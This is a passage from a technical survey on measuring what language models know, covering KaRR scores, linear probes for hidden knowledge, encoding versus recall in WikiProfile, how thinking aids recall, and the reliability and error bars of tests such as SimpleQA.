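Another test of T-REx facts ranked the model families differently from KaRR. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) did not put the relation into words. To ask for Einstein's birth year, they gave the model a list of other people and their birth years, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901", followed by "Einstein". They counted the model as correct if it rated the right answer the most probable of 100 candidates. LLaMA-7B got 69.9% of the facts right and LLaMA-65B got 83.6%, while OPT-30B, the largest OPT model they tested, got 58.8%. They didn't test OPT-175B, so the results don't strictly contradict its first place in KaRR, but it would have to score about 25 points higher than OPT-30B to beat LLaMA-65B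 on this test.

WizardLM's score shows how one ratio can make up for the other. The model passes on 16.9% of facts, but on only 1.1% when judged by the subject ratio alone. If both tests used the same threshold, then on at least 15.8% of facts the model passed even though naming the subject multiplied the probability of the right answer by no more than 22. The model may know some of these facts, with a subject ratio of, say, 10 and another ratio of 60. For others, it may be giving a stock answer that it gives for every subject.

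### Does chat training damage knowledge?

Alpaca and Vicuna are both versions of LLaMA with further training on instructions or conversations. Alpaca scored 5.6 points below LLaMA-13B and Vicuna 5.6 points above it. Dong and colleagues conclude that training on instructions can make a model less reliable about facts, while training on text from a more knowledgeable model can add knowledge. (The size of the Vicuna model is uncertain. The results table lists 13 billion parameters, but an appendix names a 7-billion version.)

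Wu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models almost always scored lower than the models they were tuned from, which agrees with the result for Alpaca but not for Vicuna. Training for chat may make a model worse at continuing lists of names and dates, which could lower its score even if it still knows the facts.

The same doubt applies to KaRR, whose templates are all beginnings of sentences. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Model Knowledge*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2023) tested whether models know which country a place is in, using both sentences to complete and questions. Vicuna-7B got 34.9% right with sentences and 73.3% with questions. OPT-2.7B, which has no instruction training, also did better with questions (55.7% against 28.3%). Paraphrasing a sentence template doesn't reveal this gap. Wang and colleagues criticize KaRR for covering alternative names but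 ignoring the form of the prompt and any misleading text before it.

Dong and colleagues also printed sample answers from the 7-billion-parameter versions of all three models. Each model completed "William Shakespeare worked as a" correctly, but none identified the Swan of Avon as Shakespeare. LLaMA's answer was a British cargo ship, Alpaca's a boatman and Vicuna's a paddle steamer. So the opening example doesn't distinguish Vicuna from Alpaca, although their overall scores are far apart.

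### Checking KaRR against people

To test whether KaRR measures knowledge, Dong and colleagues compared it with human judgments of one model, GPT2-XL. Three volunteers wrote prompts for 410 facts, about ten per fact, and revised them until the model produced the right kind of answer. For example, GPT-2 continued "The capital city of China is" with phrases like "home to", but it named cities when the prompt ended in "is called". Three other people marked each response 0 or 1, and the average was the human score for the fact.

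Kendall's tau measures how well each method's ranking of facts agrees with the human ranking. It is the share of fact pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. KaRR's tau was 0.43, so it would agree with the human ranking on about 71% of pairs if there were no ties. K-Prompts had a tau of 0.32, or about 66%. ParaRel reached 0.22, and LAMA@1, which checks only the model's first choice, reached 0.17.

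KaRR did best, but its lead over plain averaging was modest. The human scores were noisy, with a kappa of only 0.4 between raters (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In some of the human prompts, the answer was the subject or the relation, whereas KaRR predicts only the object. The noise and this mismatch would lower the correlation even for a good method.

The paper reports a p-value of 0.03 for KaRR. A p-value is the probability of getting at least as strong a correlation by chance if the two rankings were unrelated. With 410 facts, a tau of 0.43 should have a p-value many orders of magnitude smaller, so either the calculation used far fewer data points than the description suggests or it contains an error.

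The most impressive figure in the paper is KaRR's recall of 95.18%, against 78.00% for K-Prompts and 83.25% for LAMA@1. KaRR labeled as unknown 95.18% of the facts that GPT2-XL did not consistently know according to the human raters. This is not the share of known facts that KaRR finds, and a method that labels everything as unknown would score 100%. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, make the general point that when most facts are unknown, high recall is easy to achieve and precision is the informative number. Dong and colleagues don't report precision, which here is the share of facts labeled unknown that really are unknown.

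We can roughly estimate how many of KaRR's labels were correct. The researchers chose the threshold of 22 so that KaRR would label the same proportion of facts as known as the human raters did, on a sample of 200. Suppose the raters considered 15 of every 100 facts known, and KaRR also labeled 15 as known. With a recall of 95% on unknown facts, KaRR would mislabel about 4 of the 85 unknown facts as known, so 11 of its 15 "known" labels would be correct. About 73% of the "known" labels and 95% of the "unknown" ones would then be right. That would be a respectable result, but it assumes the 15% figure and that the proportions match in the larger sample. It's also unclear whether the 200 facts used to set the threshold were among the 410 used to test it.

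More importantly, all of this concerns only GPT2-XL. The other 19 models had the same threshold, but nobody checked whether a KaRR of 22 meant the same thing for them. The human check also covered only the 41 relations in LAMA, out of 600 in total.

### Tests with rewording and false facts

In another experiment, Dong and colleagues scored 4,100 facts three times, each time with a different template. KaRR's scores varied least, with a standard deviation of 0.82, slightly below ParaRel's 0.94. The standard deviation was 1.37 for LAMA@1 and 2.34 for K-Prompts (the paper gives 5.47 for K-Prompts, but seems to have swapped this with the variance). These figures appear to measure variation in total scores, which can stay stable even when many facts switch between known and unknown.

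They also tested whether KaRR would accept false facts. They looked at what GPT2-XL tended to answer when a template had no subject, and substituted these popular answers for the true ones, with about 100 facts for each of 14 relations. A good method should reject nearly all of them. The paper also reports the gap between the acceptance rates for false and true facts, from which one can work out both:

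| Method | False facts accepted | True facts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA@1 | 3.81% | 3.81% |
| LAMA@10 | 64.29% | 16.98% |
| ParaRel | 2.66% | 3.17% |
| K-Prompts | 0.00% | 7.54% |
| KaRR | 1.94% | 16.88% |

LAMA@1 accepted true and false facts equally often, so it was not a useful measure on these relations. LAMA@10 accepts any answer in the model's top ten. The false answers came from the model's top five when the prompt had no subject, so LAMA@10 was almost certain to accept many of them.

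The comparison with K-Prompts is less clear. K-Prompts accepted no false facts, but it accepted fewer than half as many true facts as KaRR. This may only mean that its threshold was stricter. To find out which method better separates true facts from false ones, one would lower the K-Prompts threshold until it accepted 1.94% of the false facts, as KaRR did, and then compare how many true facts each method accepted. Accepting more true facts isn't necessarily better, because GPT2-XL may not have known them.

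This experiment tests the stock answers that a geometric mean could let through, and few of them passed for GPT2-XL. It leaves guesses based on names untested, because the false answers were popular for the relation but unrelated to the subject.

### Comparing probabilities in other ways

KaRR removes part of the question and measures how the probability of the answer changes. *Measuring and Modifying Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Pezeshkpour, 2023) instead gives the model the answer and measures how much its predictions change. If a model already knows whom Barack Obama married, adding a sentence with that information should change its predictions very little.

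One version of this measure uses entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many words and low when it concentrates on a few:

H = −Σ P(word) × log P(word)

The tester calculates H before and after supplying the fact and takes the difference. A difference near zero counts as knowledge. But entropy ignores which word has which probability. Suppose a model first gives "Hamburg" 0.9 and "Berlin" 0.1 as the capital of Germany, and the reverse after reading the right answer. The entropy is the same both times, so the model seems to have known the capital all along. Pezeshkpour therefore also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities word by word:

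KL = Σ P_before(word) × log(P_before(word) / P_after(word))

In the Hamburg example, this is about 2.5 bits, and it would be zero if nothing had changed. This measure also has a flaw, because a model that ignored the added sentence would seem to know everything.

To test these measures, Pezeshkpour trained BERT and T5, both Google models, on facts stated more or less completely, from "John is married to Niki" down to a bare name. A good measure should find more knowledge of the facts that the model saw in fuller form. On BERT, the KL measure picked the right fact of a pair 74.5% of the time, entropy 72.2%, and the rank of the right answer 51.6%, which is close to chance. On T5, the figures were 67.8%, 66.4% and 30.9%. This is a cleaner test than asking human raters because the experimenter controls what the model could have learned, but the facts were artificial and the models small.

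Wang and colleagues subtract probabilities instead of dividing them. They place the right answer before the question to get a reference probability, then measure how far the answer's probability falls with other wordings or a misleading hint. In their example, the probability of "Switzerland" falls from 0.49 to 0.01 when the prompt changes. A measure of this kind gives little weight to tiny probabilities, so a rise from 0.01% to 0.4% would barely change the score, whereas it would change KaRR's substantially.

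Both of these measures and KaRR require the tester to know the right answer in advance. *Evaluating The Issue of Large Language Model Generating Unreliable Responses*, a summary from the lab of Lei Li, one of KaRR's creators, suggests that a chatbot could calculate a KaRR-based score for each response and try again if the score is low. An ordinary user's question has no reference answer, so the score would have to use the chatbot's own answer instead. A high score would then show only that the answer was strongly associated with the question, which can also be true of a false answer.

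### Limits and current use

Dong and colleagues name three limits of their method. It is slow because every fact needs many prompts. With six templates and five names for the subject, there are 30 wordings before counting the baselines. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Finally, it handles only simple triples, not facts that depend on several steps or on relationships among many things. Human assessment is even slower, as their annotators each needed about four hours per 100 facts.

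No KaRR scores seem to have been published for models from 2025 or 2026. Testers could calculate them for open models, but recent studies mostly count sampled answers instead, which also works when the probabilities are unavailable. Aijaz and colleagues tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English, with eight samples per question. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the valid samples were right, weakly known if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. By this standard, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and the language.

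*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) sets a much lower bar. If a model answers correctly at least once in 50 samples, the fact counts as what the paper calls latent knowledge. The model names our obscure engineer's employer 0.4% of the time, so this fact would almost certainly count as unknown in the Arabic study and would have only an 18% chance of passing the one-in-50 test. KaRR's bar for such facts is lower than either. The choice of method also matters more generally. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) tested six ways of probing a model's knowledge and found all of them inconsistent.

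Sampling also suits models that reason before they answer. KaRR uses the probability of words that come straight after the prompt, whereas a reasoning model may write hundreds of words first. When Aijaz and colleagues switched on reasoning in Gemma-4-12B, the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose from 6.5% to 9.0%. But these counting rules lack baselines like KaRR's, so lucky guesses get full credit.

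## Do models hold facts that they fail to state?

Counting a model's repeated wrong answers can't show whether it never learned a fact or stored it and failed to produce it. The difference matters to developers because a model that never learned the fact needs more training data or more parameters, while one that stored it may only need a better prompt or more computation before it answers. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by reading the model's activations as it processes candidate answers, and by restoring the text in which it probably learned the fact.

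### Ranking candidate answers

To measure knowledge by ranking, as they propose in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues list plausible answers to a question, score each one, and form every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect answer. Their measure, K, is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Ties count as failures, and random scores would give a K of about 0.5. If a question has several wordings, K is the average over them. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording, and 0 otherwise.

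K depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues use three "external" scores, which need only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the answer after the question. The second adjusts for length by taking the nth root of that probability, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. The third is P(True), for which the tester shows the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two verdicts.

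The "internal" score comes from a linear probe. The model processes the question and a candidate answer, and the probe converts a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a probability that the answer is correct. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than the best external score, Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

For example, they asked Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

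| Candidate | Correct? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
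| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| K | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Answer probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, so that pair adds nothing to K. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones.

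Still, the probe's scores are so low that a true-or-false test with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject both correct answers. K does not reflect this because it measures only the order of the answers to one question.

### Answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Each question has a single clear answer that is hard to guess. For each one, they took the model's greedy answer and drew 1,000 samples, which supplied the incorrect candidate answers. In 64% of cases the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

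They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model could answer. For each question, they used the model's correct greedy answer and a wrong answer sampled with extra randomness. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to tell familiar topics from unfamiliar ones instead of right answers from wrong ones.

The probe gave the highest average K for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

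The best external score was always P(True), so even without a probe the models were better at recognizing right answers than at producing them. The study's design exaggerates this difference, because the model generated the wrong candidates itself, while the researchers usually had to add the reference answer. Answer probability is therefore almost certain to rank the reference answer low, and might do worse than random scores. This problem affects P(True) much less, so it should explain little of the 40% gap between P(True) and the probe.

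For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires that no other correct answer appeared and that the reference answer's probability was below 1%. Some of these answers are even rarer than the obscure engineer's employer in our KaRR example, which has a probability of 0.4% and would appear about four times in 1,000 samples. Luck is unlikely to explain the probe's rankings, because the spouse questions averaged more than 200 different wrong candidates each, and a random order would rarely put the right answer first.

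Knowledge hidden this deeply is hard to use. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but a user who needs to ask the question wouldn't know the answer to add. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least from the probe, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. This can happen because a correct answer that scores higher than most of the others has a high K even if it doesn't rank first.

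### Does the probe find the fact or a clue?

A probe learns from labeled examples, and it may succeed by using clues that don't amount to knowing the fact. The Volvo question is an awkward example because it contains half of its own answer. A probe that had only learned to prefer companies whose names match the product would rank both Volvo answers at the top. Poerner and colleagues removed questions of this kind from the LAMA test, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions containing the full reference answer, but the Volvo question passes that filter because it doesn't contain all of "Volvo Buses".

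The form of the answers might also help the probe pick the right one. In the training examples, the right answers were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The probe may therefore have learned to give higher scores to neat, conventional names, which reference answers usually are. A tester could check this by adding a neat wrong answer, such as the reference answer to another question, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

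A more general worry is that the false statements used to test probes can be too implausible. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) points out that an influential earlier test included statements like "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which take little knowledge to reject. Gekhman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using wrong answers generated by the model itself. In the Volvo example, the probe had to reject "BMW", which the model generated 76% of the time.

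They were also right to worry about familiarity. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations before it had generated any of its answer. On three models, these probes separated facts the model knew from facts it got wrong in all eight samples, with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen known fact scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 0.5 is chance.) Predictions from the question's length or its topic's popularity had an AUC of at most 0.60. The probes can't have been detecting whether an answer was correct, because the model hadn't started one yet. K mostly avoids this problem, since the topic is equally familiar for every candidate answer to the same question.

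K protects less well against strong but misleading associations. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. If a model says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he studied according to their example, its activations may look much like those behind a correct answer. A probe could then rank a false answer highly because the model links it closely to the subject.

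The definition of K averages over all wordings of a question, but the experiment used only one, to save computation. A K* of 1 therefore means a perfect ranking for that wording, and the ranking might not be perfect for a paraphrase.

The experiment shows that the activations contain information about which answer is right, and that the models' output probabilities don't fully use it. Some of this information may not be stored knowledge of the particular fact.

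Other studies have found similar gaps. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes picked the right option more often than the models did. Without using probes, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that when a model answered wrongly or expressed uncertainty, the correct answer was often among the candidates with high probability.

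*Revealing economic facts* (2025) used linear models to estimate statistics from language models' activations. With a few dozen labeled examples, these estimates were often better than the language models' written answers, especially for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, a linear model might estimate a county's unemployment rate from what the language model has learned about the county's location and industries, even if the language model hasn't stored the rate itself.

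The dispute is not over. The title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) continues with the words "Mostly Not".

### Restoring the original context

Probes need a model's activations, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models. Calderon and colleagues look for stored facts using only text. They assume that a model reproduces a fact most easily in the context where it learned the fact, and that this context was probably Wikipedia. Their test set, WikiProfile, has ten questions for each of its 2,150 facts, including the four described earlier.

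One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money. The tester gives the model the start of the band's Wikipedia article, which says that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the group, and cuts the text off after "along with bassist". The model should continue with "Bobby Paterson". In another task, the tester gives the same passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the bassist's name.

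The four questions without the passage ask for the bassist or, in reverse, give Paterson's name and ask for the band. Each direction has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in everyday language. (The other four of the ten are multiple-choice versions of these.)

A fact counts as encoded if, on at least one of the two tasks with context, more than half of the responses graded correct or incorrect are correct. It counts as known if the same is true for each of the four questions without context.

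They tested knowledge with and without thinking, the intermediate text a model generates before its final answer. They always tested encoding without thinking, so that the model couldn't work out the answer step by step. They used the results to place each fact in one of five profiles. The last four columns give the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, shown here with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

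| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | yes or no | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
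| Encoding failure | no | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, although the newer GPT-5.2 encoded only 92%. Without thinking, the leading models failed to recall 25–33% of the facts. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-5, it recovered 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points, or 64%.

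Larger models did better mostly because they encoded more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main bottleneck for leading models, and that making them bigger may help less than improving their recall of what they already store.

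Gemini 3 Pro encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them less reliably. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited.

### Reversed questions

Models often learn that A is B and then fail when asked what B is, a weakness called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. But when the questions were multiple-choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

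Answering a multiple-choice question about Bobby Paterson's band correctly doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stored a link from Paterson to the band. The options include "Love and Money", so the model could recall the fact in its original direction, that the band's bassist was Bobby Paterson, and match that name to the question. The correct answer does show that the model has learned something about the connection, which would not be apparent from its failure on the reversed question alone.

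Reversed questions account for much of the recall gap. GPT-5 failed on about 35% of its encoded facts under the full definition, but on only 17% when the test used just the direct questions. Roughly half of its recall failures therefore concern facts that it gets right under both direct wordings.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four of the other tasks. This difference in scoring alone can produce a large gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently. It would encode 96% of the facts (1 − 0.2²) and know 41% of them (0.8⁴), even though all the tasks are equally hard.

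Results for the same fact are usually correlated, which makes the effect smaller. The asymmetry is also reasonable, because one correct answer is evidence that a fact is stored, whereas a model that knows the fact reliably should still answer correctly when the question changes. Still, the size of the gap depends partly on how many questions the tester asks. With eight questions instead of four, recall would look worse for the same models.

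Wording seems to add little to the gap. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the formal and everyday versions of the questions and found no significant difference. But these tests compare total scores, so gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

A more serious concern is that the passage makes the answer easier to guess. About 100 words precede the blank, and a model that had learned about the Glasgow music scene might name the right bassist without having stored this fact. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select answers that were not guessable, but it can't have caught every clue. Larger models presumably guess better, so better guessing could partly explain why encoding rises with size. Passages about events after a model's training ended would provide a check, because the model could complete them only by guessing.

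The test covers facts that models are especially likely to have stored. This probably explains the rates of 95–98% for answers like "Bobby Paterson", which guessing alone could hardly produce. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately looked for facts that even small models might have encoded. They warn that their findings may not apply to other sources. A leading model may well have stored far less from local newspapers or company reports.

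### Checking against the training data

For most models, nobody outside the company can check whether a fact was in the training data. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They wrote four-option questions about things whose names appear exactly once in the data and compared them with questions about frequently mentioned things.

On the rare names, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option 54% of the time, while a linear probe scored 84%. With the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose to 68% and the probe still scored 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller model had encoded rare facts that it could not retrieve, and that this problem shrinks as models grow.

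They also warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The probe score measures how well correctness can be read from the activations, and its chance level need not be the 25% that applies to the questions. For frequent names, for example, the largest model answered 92% of the questions correctly, but its probe scored only 72%. Comparing these scores directly would imply that the model states facts it doesn't hold.

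Ye and colleagues also asked the three models about events after their release, leaving out every question that any of them could answer without options. The models still chose the right option 33–44% of the time. They can't have learned these facts in training, so they must have used clues in the questions and options. Choosing the right option is therefore weaker evidence of stored knowledge than producing the answer, which also weakens the argument from reversed multiple-choice questions.

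### Why thinking helps

It is less obvious why intermediate steps would help a model recall where a band first played than why they would help with arithmetic. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. The steps might make answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. They might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or they might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

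The models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently, whereas greater variety would have made their answers less consistent. The Gemma 3 models, which had no such training, more often got at least one of eight responses right when prompted to reason step by step, but they were less consistent. Thinking also recovered 40–65% of the failures on encoded facts and at most 20% of those on facts that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence of retrieval. It is suggestive, but a fact that a model can't produce even with the original passage in front of it is probably also harder to infer.

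In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied the mechanism more directly, using models whose thinking can be switched on and off. They replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, accuracy was 20.6% without thinking, 26.2% with the filler and 27.9% with ordinary thinking. On questions like those in *Inside-Out*, the corresponding figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. The filler therefore produced most of the improvement on single answers.

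Repeating the sentence worked better than using it once, which suggests that the extra computation helps, not just the switch to thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. This experiment may be the best evidence that models hold facts they fail to state. The filler contains no clues, so whatever made the right answer more likely was already in the model's parameters.

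The content of the thinking text helps too. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. To test whether such lists help, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues extracted the facts from the thinking text, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. This may not be pure retrieval, because a list of the first nine kings also narrows down the possible answers.

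Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. In WikiProfile, it reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2, and Gemini 3 Pro's disadvantage on rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5. But models don't necessarily make the best use of thinking by default. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to think step by step improved their recall, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics and coding problems. Training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions also improved recall.

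The facts that a model generates while thinking can be false. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues checked them with a web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false intermediate facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts with correct intermediate facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, though a system that can check those facts on the web could also look up the answer there.

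## How far can a test score be trusted beyond the questions asked?

A model that gets 40% of a test's questions right may do better or worse on other questions. The test may happen to contain unusually hard questions, some of its reference answers may be wrong, and the grader may have made mistakes. Statisticians can estimate these kinds of error, but many reports of test scores leave the estimates out. It is harder to say anything about the facts that no tester has asked about, which are the great majority.

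### SimpleQA and its corrected version

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, the OpenAI test behind several of the results above. Human annotators wrote its 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question must have a single answer that won't change over time. A second annotator answered every question independently, and questions stayed in the test only if the two answers matched. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

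SimpleQA's annotators also had to make the questions hard. They checked each question against four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new one if all four were correct. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that a model knows 40% of facts.

To check the reference answers, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were actually right and 13 were the annotator's own mistakes. The other 28 revealed faults in the test, so Wei and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 3%. For example, reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. An error rate of 3% would lower a score of 40% by only about one point, but if a model scores 95%, faulty questions could account for more than half of its apparent mistakes.

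Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found other problems. The test had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for instance, probably because one annotator had found an easy way to produce hard questions. They cut the test to 1,000 questions and recorded the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, after each step. (The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions attempted.)

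| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect websites' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct disputed answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
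| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Of the 1,218 questions, 145 (12%) were dropped because sources disagreed or the question was ambiguous. This seems to contradict the 3% estimate, but the way the questions were chosen explains at least part of the difference. Among similar questions, the selection favored ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Good models will all appear to fail a question if its reference answer is wrong, so this rule tends to collect faulty questions.

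Selecting questions this way may also have distorted comparisons between models. The three models that scored significantly lower on the new test than on the old one were GPT-4o, which was used in the selection, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors of the Claude model used in it. A test built from a model's failures will make that model, and probably closely related models, look worse.

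A later test from Google starts with different questions. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), its recall questions cover topics that many users have shown interest in, and Wikipedia must support every answer. But its developers, too, kept only questions that remained hard for models. None of these tests measures how often a model answers people's ordinary questions correctly.

### How much depends on the choice of questions?

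Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of similar questions. The standard error measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole set. If p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 40% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is √(0.24/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 37% to 43%. With all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points.

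This interval only allows for luck in the choice of questions. For SimpleQA, the "similar questions" are those that the same annotators might have written to make GPT-4 fail, and no formula can turn the result into a score on, say, medical questions. The formula also fails on small tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the standard error is zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such formulas work well with thousands of questions but give unreliable intervals for small, specialized tests.

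Drawing several responses to each question makes the score more precise, up to a point. In an example of Miller's, where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two responses per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. No number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that running the whole test several times has the same weakness, because the spread between the scores shows the effect of sampling responses but not the effect of choosing different questions.

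Turning off a model's randomness removes sampling noise, but it can also change what the test measures. Suppose a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one-third and 1 across the questions. With ordinary sampling, the model averages 67%. With greedy decoding, which always picks the more likely answer, the model gets every question with a probability above one-half right, and its average rises to 75%.

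### Comparing two models

Two models that take the same test often find the same questions hard, and a good comparison makes use of this. Here are invented results for models A and B on 1,000 questions:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 300 | 100 |
| A wrong | 140 | 460 |

Model A scores 40% and model B scores 44%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, so B's lead could be due to chance.

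A paired comparison looks at the difference on each question instead. The difference is zero on 760 questions, so only the other 240 can favor either model:

standard error = √((0.24 − 0.04²) / 1,000) = 1.5 points

The interval is now 1 to 7 points, so the same answers show that B is probably better.

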